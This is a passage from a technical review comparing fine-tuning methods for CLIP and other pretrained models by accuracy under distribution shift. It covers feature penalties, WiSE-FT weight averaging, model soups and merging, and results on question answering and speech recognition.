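This makes the changes easier to inspect, but it adds little accuracy. SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on the four shifted ImageNet sets, compared with 64.5% for the plain feature penalty from the table of formulas. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over direct regularisation marginal. Both methods add little computation, and SAE-FT increased total training time by about 5%.

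### The methods on one model

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the average accuracy on the four shifted test sets that all three papers use. ARF is FLYP with replay of image-caption pairs from CC3M.

| Method | Reported by | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nam | 68.2 | 62.0 | 76.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
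| Zero-shot | Suzuki, Morelli | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Suzuki | 81.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 55.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | Nam | 82.8 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 57.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | Morelli | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| L2-SP | Nam | 82.9 | 72.6 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 39.7 | 57.3 |
| CAR-FT | Nam | 83.2 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 59.4 |
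| CAR-FT | Morelli | 81.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| FLYP | Suzuki | 82.2 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| LP-FT | Suzuki | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| SnD | Suzuki | 82.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 |
| ARF | Suzuki | 82.7 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.8 | 50.3 | 62.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | Nam | 83.3 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 62.7 |
| Feature penalty | Morelli | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
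| SAE-FT | Morelli | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
| DiVE | Suzuki | 82.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 64.7 |

Suzuki and colleagues say their starting model was trained on LAION-400M, but its zero-shot accuracies exactly match those of OpenAI's model in Morelli and colleagues' table, so both groups probably used the same weights.

The same method can score very differently in different papers. Full fine-tuning varies by almost four points on average and CAR-FT by about three. Morelli and colleagues took their figures for both methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. The top three methods differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to rank them. WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, is also close to them at 64.4% in Morelli and colleagues' comparison.

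The averages make most methods look better than zero-shot CLIP, but that is largely because of ImageNetV2, where even full fine-tuning gains about ten points. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A alone, the methods separate more clearly:

- **Above zero-shot:** SAE-FT and the plain feature penalty beat the zero-shot model on all three sets. DiVE beats it on two and is 0.4 points lower on ImageNet-R, with an average gain of three points.
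- **About level:** Lipsum-FT, ARF and SnD average within a point of their zero-shot models, with losses on ImageNet-R that gains on ImageNet-Sketch offset.
- **Below zero-shot:** LP-FT averages 1.5 points less than the zero-shot model, FLYP 2.1 less and L2-SP 6.1 less. LP-FT and FLYP greatly reduce the 8.7-point loss from full fine-tuning in the same paper, while L2-SP hardly changes the loss that Nam and colleagues measured.

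CAR-FT falls in the middle group by one paper's figures and in the last by the other's.

Results on other models are similar. On the larger CLIP transformer, ViT-L/14, SAE-FT again beat the zero-shot model on all four shifted sets, and Lipsum-FT matched or beat it, to within 0.1 points. On SigLIP 2, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 91.7% to 75.1%, while SAE-FT lowered it only to 90.2%.

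### Whether preserving features preserves robustness

Suzuki and colleagues' results support the general claim. The team computed the cosine distances between many images and captions before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning preserved the pattern of distances. The table lists this correlation alongside average accuracy on the five shifted sets and, to measure forgetting, on ten other classification tasks.

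| Method | Correlation with original distances | Shifted accuracy (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 0.825 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| SnD | 0.847 | 60.7 | 54.4 |
| FLYP with replay | 0.850 | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| DiVE with cosine similarities | 0.949 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| DiVE, image-caption part only | 0.976 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| DiVE, average part only | 0.978 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| DiVE | 0.981 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

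The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, but the gain from FLYP to DiVE is much larger on other tasks (14.2 points) than under distribution shift (3.7 points). All seven rows come from one team's variations on FLYP, using one model.

This relation has limits. Morelli and colleagues measured feature similarity with CKA, which is 1 for unchanged features. CKA was 0.40 after full fine-tuning, 0.83 with WiSE-FT, and 1.00 (rounded) with the feature penalty. WiSE-FT and the feature penalty differed by only 0.1 points in accuracy under distribution shift, so preserving the features more closely than WiSE-FT did brought almost no further gain.

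The linear probe is a more serious counterexample, because it keeps the features exactly but averaged only 54.4% on the four shifted sets in Nam and colleagues' runs and 58.1% in Kumar and colleagues'. The feature penalty, which keeps the features only nearly the same, reached 64.5%. The difference probably comes from the heads. Morelli and colleagues closely followed the set-up of Wortsman and colleagues, in which the head starts from the sentence vectors and trains with a small learning rate. A linear probe fits its head to ImageNet without either constraint. No experiment has separated the effect of the head from that of the features, but preserving the features evidently isn't enough if the head can change freely.

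Nam and colleagues also found that LP-FT moved CLIP's features less than fine-tuning from a head initialized to zeros, but was less accurate under shift. In their DomainNet runs, the features of shifted images moved further than those of the training photographs, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues had measured on Living-17. Smaller or more even movement therefore does not reliably indicate that a model is robust.

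Preserving pretrained features can also limit a model's performance when those features are poor. On iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, zero-shot CLIP has a macro F1 of only about 11 under shift. In Morelli and colleagues' table, full fine-tuning scored 35.6 and the feature penalty scored 34.7. SAE-FT scored 38.1, although its runs varied by 1.6 points. Similarly, Trivedi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models did best when their features changed most.

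### Tuning and in-distribution accuracy

A developer who can't see the shifted data has to choose settings by in-distribution accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues chose the strength of DiVE's penalty this way, picking from five values on ImageNet's validation images, then used it unchanged on two other datasets. Their reported in-distribution accuracy may be slightly too high because it comes from the same validation images, but the shifted results aren't affected. The weight of 0.99 in the running average is harder to justify by in-distribution accuracy, because with the first part of the penalty alone, ImageNet accuracy was 82.4% or 82.5% whatever the weight, while shifted accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 62.9%.

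The methods weren't tuned equally either. All were tuned over the same five learning rates, but SnD and the replay method kept the penalty strengths from their original papers. Suzuki and colleagues report that a stronger SnD penalty severely lowered in-distribution accuracy. Morelli and colleagues' feature penalty, which also discourages any movement, reached 82.8% on ImageNet, so a strict penalty doesn't necessarily prevent learning. Their penalty applies to the target images rather than web images, which may explain the difference.

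For SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues report searching for settings that balance the two penalties, but they don't say which data guided the choice. Their selected strength gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.6% under shift. The weakest strength they list gave 83.2% on ImageNet, so a developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would have picked it and lost about half a point under shift. The autoencoder's design matters more than the penalty strength. Other dictionary sizes and numbers of active directions gave average accuracies of 60.7% to 62.4% under shift, though the penalties weren't retuned for them. The chosen design also had the best ImageNet accuracy, so a developer could have found it without shifted data.

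Lipsum-FT raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Nam and colleagues compared different text lengths, and the one they adopted, eight tokens, had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and almost the highest average accuracy under shift. It was at most 0.2 points below the other lengths on ImageNet and at most 0.6 points above them under shift. These differences are too small to account for Lipsum-FT's 5.6-point lead over full fine-tuning.

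Most of these methods are at least as accurate as full fine-tuning on ImageNet, the in-distribution data. In their own papers' comparisons, Lipsum-FT gained 0.5 points, DiVE 1.2 and SAE-FT 1.6. Nam and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate or training for fewer steps also protects accuracy under distribution shift, but lowers accuracy on the target data. It is therefore unlikely that these methods are more robust merely because they train less. Each method still has a tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy. Raising SAE-FT's penalty from the weakest to the strongest setting lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.8% to 78.9%.

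## Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

The methods above restrict what fine-tuning can change. Weight interpolation lets full fine-tuning run as usual and edits the model afterwards. Its best-known form is WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which Wortsman and colleagues introduced. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the final model has the weights

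θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

One first builds a head from CLIP's sentence vectors and saves a copy of the whole model. After fine-tuning, one replaces every weight with a weighted average of its saved and fine-tuned values. The mixing coefficient α sets the share of the fine-tuned value, from 0 for the pretrained model to 1 for the fine-tuned model. For example, a weight that went from 0.20 to 0.26 becomes 0.23 at α = 0.5. The result is a single network, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before, and trying another α requires no training.

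### Results for CLIP

The table shows the best CLIP model of 2021, fully fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test set | α = 0 (zero-shot) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
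| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on all six test sets, though it leads the zero-shot model by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. Its average accuracy on the shifted test sets is 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model's and 3.5 above the zero-shot model's. However, averaging recovers only part of the lead over ordinary models that was lost in fine-tuning. By the ImageNetV2 trend used earlier, effective robustness is +1.8 points at α = 0.5, compared with −0.1 for the fine-tuned model and +5.8 for the zero-shot model.

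The smaller ViT-B/16 gained even more. It scored 81.3% on ImageNet and 53.8% under distribution shift after full fine-tuning, and averaging at α = 0.5 raised these scores to 81.7% and 63.0%. Averaging can also help on the target task alone. On CIFAR-10, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 98.6% to 99.3%, halving its errors.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Averaging removed the tradeoff between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, even at the higher rate. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights did not match the best accuracies they reached by varying α.

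The only alternatives that matched these results also averaged weights. One was a moving average that starts at θ₀ and, after each training step, becomes β times its old value plus 1 − β times the new weights. After T steps, θ₀ has a coefficient of βᵀ in the average. This is equivalent to WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, using an average of the weights from all the training steps in place of the final weights.

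### Other datasets and other pretrained models

Averaging also worked on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, even though CLIP's zero-shot model performs poorly on them, unlike on ImageNet and its variants. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except on iWildCam, where they are macro F1. For FMoW under shift, the score is the accuracy in the worst region.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fully fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
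|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in-distribution | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, shifted | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, in-distribution | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |

Averaging can help even when the pretrained model has a low zero-shot score. On images from unfamiliar camera traps, the pretrained model scored 15.5 and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9. Averaging their weights added 6.2 points to the fine-tuned model's score. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames for which Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head, averaging raised accuracy from 66.5% to 89.7%, which was still below the zero-shot model's 95.8%.

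They also tried four other pretrained models. ALIGN and the two sizes of BASIC were trained on images and text, as CLIP was. The fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-H/14, was trained on JFT's class labels, so it has no text encoder. To give it a zero-shot head, they manually matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes.

| Model | ImageNet: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Shifted: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
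|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

Averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift above the fine-tuned model's in every case, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 points for the JFT model. Setting α = 0.8 was a better compromise for the JFT model, which gained 2.2 points under shift and lost at most 0.2 on ImageNet. BASIC-L remained slightly below its zero-shot accuracy under shift.

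### Averaging two heads

If training changes only the head, it is easy to see what averaging does. Both models then share the features g(x), and the averaged model's class scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁.

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores. So averaging the weights of a linear head gives exactly the same result as running both models and averaging their outputs, an old technique called ensembling.

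Ensembling helps when the two models make mistakes on different images and whichever model is right is more confident. Suppose that for a painted lemon the zero-shot head gives "lemon" a score of 5 and "orange" 2, while the fine-tuned head gives them 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model answers "lemon", because the zero-shot head's margin of 3 is larger than the fine-tuned head's margin of 1.

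Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. The fine-tuned head had the larger margin between its two highest scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot head had the larger margin under shift. When the heads disagreed, the averaged model agreed with the zero-shot head more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. At α = 0.5, it scored 83.7% on ImageNet and averaged 75.9% under shift, where the linear probe alone averaged 72.6%. Because the features never changed, the improvement under shift did not come from repairing them.

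### Averaging all the weights

With every weight trained, the algebra no longer holds, because a network multiplies its layers' weights together. Take the smallest possible case, f(x) = vbx, with two weights v and b. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. For two general settings, the averaged outputs exceed the output of the averaged weights by

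(v₁ − v₀)(b₁ − b₀)x/4.

The difference is small if fine-tuning moved the weights only a little. If they moved from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), averaging the outputs gives 1.16x and averaging the weights gives 1.155x. Weight averaging can therefore behave much like ensembling when the two models' weights are close, but it can fail completely when they are far apart.

Whether two large networks are close enough is a matter for measurement. Researchers say that two weight settings with similar accuracy have linear mode connectivity if accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. A stretch of the line where the loss rises is a barrier. When the endpoints differ in accuracy, Wortsman and colleagues use the condition

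A((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≥ (1 − α)A(θ₀) + αA(θ₁) for every α from 0 to 1,

where A is accuracy on a given test set. The right-hand side is what one would get by picking one of the two models at random for each image, with probability α for the fine-tuned one. CLIP met the condition on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. At the midpoint, picking at random would average 71.0% under shift, and the averaged weights reached 76.9%.

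This has been observed in particular models, but no theorem guarantees it for a network like CLIP, and Wortsman and colleagues leave the shape of the loss along the line as an open problem. They cite earlier findings that interpolating between networks trained from separate random starts gives accuracy no better than chance, whereas interpolating between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually works well. A shared starting point seems to matter, which would explain why a pretrained model can be successfully averaged with its fine-tuned version.

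### A theory of cancelling mistakes

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that WiSE-FT correctly classified some images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model got wrong. Choosing the more confident model can't explain these correct classifications, which made up a substantial share of each shifted set. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than WiSE-FT's gain over the better of the two models, so WiSE-FT did slightly worse than that model on the remaining images.

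They attribute this to the two models favoring different wrong classes when they make mistakes. Suppose a classifier must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which indicates the class in any dataset. Background and fur are spurious features, which match the class in training but may not elsewhere. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. For a brown-furred dog standing on grass, the first model gives dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0) and predicts "cow". The second gives (0.4, 0, 0.6) and predicts "camel". Averaging the scores gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the combined prediction is "dog".

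The mathematical version has three classes. In training, every feature indicates the right class. Under shift, each spurious feature independently becomes uninformative with probability p and then indicates one of the three classes at random. In the simplest case, each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, with no overlap. A single model goes wrong when its spurious features outvote its invariant ones. With ties broken at random, the averaged model's error rate is

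2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729,

which is 2.7% at p = 0.9. Lin and colleagues give p³/9 for a single model, or 8.1%. Their formula seems to undercount ties, since a full count gives 5p³/27, or 13.5%. Averaging helps a great deal either way.

For a model with nᵥ invariant and nₛ spurious features, accuracy rises with

t = (1 − p)√nₛ + nᵥ/√nₛ.

Averaging two such models with separate features multiplies t by √2. The evidence for the correct class doubles, but the random votes partly cancel, so their combined size grows only by a factor of √2. Adding spurious features can therefore improve accuracy under shift, as long as they differ from the ones already present. But if one model has learned no invariant features, the average can be worse than the other model alone.

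In the theory, averaging weights also gives the same predictions as averaging outputs if the two models share no features. A feature that both models use counts twice as much as an unshared one under output averaging, and four times as much under weight averaging because it appears in both the averaged features and the averaged head. This greater emphasis on shared features helps if they are mostly invariant.

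These results assume that features are orthogonal, noise is small, data are unlimited, and each model uses the head that best fits the training data given its features. Under these assumptions, both models are almost perfect in-distribution, whereas the zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 model that Lin and colleagues used has 68% accuracy on ImageNet. Their controlled experiment also differs from WiSE-FT because they averaged the outputs, not the weights, of two networks trained from different random starts. The training data were handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches as spurious features. At p = 0.7, averaging raised accuracy from about 71% to 79%. It gained little with a single coloured patch, which both networks learned to use.

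There is better support for the prediction that averaging helps less when one model is much more confident than the other. The larger scores dominate the average, so the models' mistakes no longer cancel. Fine-tuned CLIP is overconfident. On ImageNet-A it was right 37% of the time, but it gave its answers an average probability of over 70%. Lin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned with label smoothing and Mixup, which soften the training labels, and then averaged the weights as usual. Accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% for WiSE-FT to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. The two techniques also improved the fine-tuned model itself, but dividing the ordinary fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging brought nearly the same gain, so the balance of confidence does seem to matter.

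### When interpolation fails

Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights doesn't always produce a model more robust than the pretrained one. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, interpolated between zero-shot CLIP and nine versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some of the nine, no interpolated model beat the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A. Zero-shot CLIP is far more accurate than fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-A, so an interpolated model can fall short of it and still improve on the fine-tuned one. Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics*, found that interpolation paths without barriers tended to give larger gains under shift. Smaller learning rates and training without data augmentation gave lower error under shift.

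Abdollahpoorrostam traced the failures to individual layers by interpolating one layer at a time while keeping the rest at their zero-shot values. In two failing models, setting a random half of the weights in the suspect layers to zero before interpolating prevented the collapse. The proposed warning sign is a layer where disturbing the weights barely changes the loss. But successful models also had such a layer at their best α, so this sign alone doesn't separate failure from success.

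Interpolating between two networks may produce less accurate ones even when there is no barrier between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports near-zero barriers between networks trained on different wavelength bands of satellite images, yet the interpolated networks could lose up to 15% accuracy. Barriers can also appear between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned on the same data. The classifiers fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar sentences differently. For example, one cluster ignored word order, while another relied on shortcuts in the syntax.

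WiSE-FT also needs a pretrained model that has some accuracy on the task before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning starts from a random head, the model at α = 0 performs at chance, and averaging mixes random numbers into the trained head. Building the head from CLIP's sentence vectors avoids this, as did building it from hand-matched classes for the JFT model. A head from a linear probe would also work, but the probe itself loses accuracy under shift, and that loss would carry over.

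### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Choosing the α with the highest in-distribution accuracy, the obvious rule when there is no shifted data, consistently gives a value that is too high. The next table shows the average accuracy under shift, in per cent, for several rules applied to the sweeps that Wortsman and colleagues published, in which α varies in steps of 0.05. A range means that several values of α tied on ImageNet.

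| Rule for choosing α | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 74.9–76.0 | 59.8–61.4 | 75.6–76.2 |
| Lowest α that matches full fine-tuning on ImageNet | 77.3 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| Always 0.5 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 78.4 |
| Best under shift (needs shifted data) | 77.4 | 63.5 | 78.4 |

Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and for these models its accuracy under shift is at most half a point below that of the best α. Choosing the lowest α that doesn't reduce ImageNet accuracy works about as well for CLIP and is safer for in-distribution accuracy, but it loses part of the gain for ALIGN. In experiments that trained only the head, the best α was low with one image per class and higher with more images.

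Outside image classification, 0.5 is a less reliable default. In object detection, *Losing the name before the box* (2026) found that 0.25 held up when tested on a setting that the researchers had not used to choose it. In a speech recogniser, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found that errors on the main held-out set rose steadily as the weights moved towards the pretrained model. For models that score chatbot answers, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports some benefit at 0.75 but worse results on both source and target data at lower values.

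Some published results come from the same benchmarks that were used to choose α. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which presents a model for fashion search, discloses this and argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The resulting error is probably small, but the scores still depend on having labelled examples of the shift, which makes the problem easier than the one most developers face.

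### Soups and their successors

A model soup is the plain average of the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different settings. A greedy soup adds a model only if doing so raises the soup's accuracy on validation data. Soups don't require a usable zero-shot model, but they take many training runs.

Model Stock reduces the number of runs to two. In each layer, it takes the two changes that fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights, averages them, and multiplies the result by

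λ = 2s/(1 + s),

where s is the cosine similarity of the two changes. If the runs changed the layer in the same direction, s is 1 and the layer keeps the full average change. If s is 0.5, it keeps two-thirds. If the changes have nothing in common, the layer returns to its pretrained weights. Agreement between the runs takes the place of a hand-picked α.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. For a substantial share of the pairs, the averaged model did worse than the better of the two models both on ImageNet and under shift. The pairs that improved on both were those whose changes were well aligned.

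The same team's own method, MonoSoup, needs one fine-tuned model and no data. It splits each layer's change into a few strong directions and many weak ones, using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size. It then multiplies the weak part by

w = r + (1 − r)√e

and the strong part by 1 − w. Here e is the weak part's share of the squared size of the change, and r is the squared ratio of the largest weak component to the largest overall. A change spread over many weak directions gives a high w. When w is 0.5, both parts are halved and the layer is the same as in WiSE-FT at α = 0.5, so MonoSoup amounts to a choice of mixing coefficient for each layer and each part of it. Discarding the weak directions altogether lowered accuracy on ImageNet and under shift, even when the strong ones held 95% of the squared size.

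The table gives accuracies in per cent for the ViT-B/32 models, with the five usual shifted sets in the last column.

| Model | Fine-tuned models needed | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup of all 70 | 70 | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Greedy soup | up to 70 | 81.0 | 50.7 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 1 | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| The same with MonoSoup | 1 | 80.3 | 48.9 |
| Best single model under shift | 1 | 78.1 | 50.7 |
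| The same with MonoSoup | 1 | 78.2 | 50.9 |
| Worst single model under shift | 1 | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| The same with MonoSoup | 1 | 78.0 | 42.8 |

MonoSoup helps poor models most. It is reported to match the soups when it starts from the model with the best accuracy under shift, but a developer could identify that model only with shifted data. When it starts from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, its accuracy under shift is 1.8 points below the greedy soup's. Setting the threshold for the strong part by hand narrows that gap to less than a point.

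Anchored weight search instead uses more data. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, start with two fine-tuned models and their average as candidates. They move each candidate towards or away from the pretrained weights in steps, keep any move that raises accuracy on a validation set, average the candidates, and repeat with smaller steps. Their results, in per cent, are for another pair of ViT-B/32 models, and the figure under shift averages only ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

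| Method | Validation data for the search | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned model | none | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
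| Anchored search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |

The search does worse than Model Stock on both measures when it is guided by ImageNet images. It beats Model Stock under shift only when guided by labelled shifted images, drawn from 20% of one of the three sets, and it then loses accuracy on ImageNet. The benefit carries over between shifts, since a search guided by sketches also reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with Model Stock's 32.4%. Buades and Lisani don't compare the search with WiSE-FT using an α chosen on the same shifted images, so the gain may come largely from the data rather than the search.

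### What recovery implies about the damage

Averaging raised fully fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 79.8% back to 89.4%, with no new data and no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning therefore hadn't moved the weights too far for averaging to recover the pretrained behaviour. Some recovery is guaranteed near α = 0, where the model is almost the pretrained one. The result at α = 0.5 is more informative because the model also keeps all the accuracy it gained on ImageNet. But averaging uses a saved copy of the pretrained weights, so the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still contain what the model seemed to have lost.

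This fits the feature-distortion argument. In that argument's two-dimensional example, fine-tuning from a head of 1 stretched the feature along the training direction, from (0.707, 0.707) to (0.884, 0.707), which tilted the line between the two classes by 6.3 degrees. Averaging the weights at α = 0.5 gives a feature of (0.795, 0.707) and reduces the tilt to 3.4 degrees. The loss of text alignment is a weaker general explanation, because averaging also helped the JFT model, which never had a text encoder.

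Undoing distortion can't explain the whole gain, though. In the example, the pretrained model already separates the classes perfectly, so the averaged model can approach its accuracy but not exceed it. The averaged CLIP model was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, and it correctly classified some images that both original models got wrong. Cancelling mistakes is a better explanation for those images, because the pretrained model hadn't classified them correctly either.

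## Language models, speech recognition, object detection and robot control

Fine-tuning can also make models other than image classifiers less accurate under distribution shift. The clearest case is speech recognition, where fine-tuned models made fewer mistakes on audio like their training data and more on other audio. In question answering, the evidence is that fine-tuning shrinks a model's lead over other models. Experiments on robots and object detectors measure loss of robustness only in part, because they also measure how well a new skill carries over to new scenes and how much a model forgets.

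| Field | In-distribution test | Shifted test of the same task | Test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Held-out questions from the training dataset | Questions from 15 other datasets | None |
| Speech recognition | Speech like the training audio | Other recordings in the same language | None |
| Robot control | The trained task in its original scene | The trained task with new objects, backgrounds or cameras | Other tasks |
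| Object detection | New images of the trained classes | None | Objects from classes left out of fine-tuning |

### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The 15 shifted datasets drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, Reddit, news articles, medical papers and film plots. They scored the models by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

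The fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend regardless of architecture, and their size made little difference to their robustness. Awadalla and colleagues used this trend as their reference, so it describes pretrained models after fine-tuning, whereas the ImageNet trend describes models trained from scratch. Fully fine-tuned language models therefore have an effective robustness of about zero by construction, and the measure is informative for comparing other ways of using a pretrained model with full fine-tuning.

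Models that answered without any training examples, or with only a few in the prompt (in-context learning, which changes no weights), were well above the trend. Fine-tuning on more data brought models closer to it. When the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, GPT models scored higher on SQuAD but had lower average effective robustness. CLIP's effective robustness also fell as its linear probe was trained on more labelled images.

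Even so, the best model on SQuAD, which was fully fine-tuned, did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best in-context model, and it scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD. In-context learning's high effective robustness therefore didn't make it the better choice for shifted questions. Because these were different models, the comparison doesn't show how fine-tuning changed either of them.

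The output layer seemed to matter, consistent with the feature-distortion argument. Many of the fine-tuned models had a new, randomly initialised head that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. Others generated the answer with their existing output layer. With few training examples, the models that kept their output layer were above the trend, and those with a new head were close to it. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the most robust of these models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were also larger than the other models fine-tuned on few examples.

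LoRA, prefix tuning and two kinds of adapter, which all train fewer weights, were not noticeably more or less robust than training every weight. Two adversarial training methods designed to improve robustness had no clear effect either. LoRA greatly reduced forgetting in Xia's CLIP experiments, but those measured accuracy on other tasks.

The pattern also varied between datasets. On new questions about Wikipedia, every model scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so the models differed little in robustness. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage over fine-tuned ones, except for two of the larger models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. All these results use SQuAD as the only training dataset, and they don't cover the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly use on language models.

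### Speech recognition

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* describes a Turkish speech recogniser that came first on public test sets but did worse than its pretrained version elsewhere. The pretrained model was OpenAI's Whisper large-v3-turbo, a smaller and faster version of Whisper large-v3. The developer fine-tuned it with LoRA on 997 hours of Turkish audio chosen to resemble the leaderboard's public test sets. More than half the audio came from one podcast collection.

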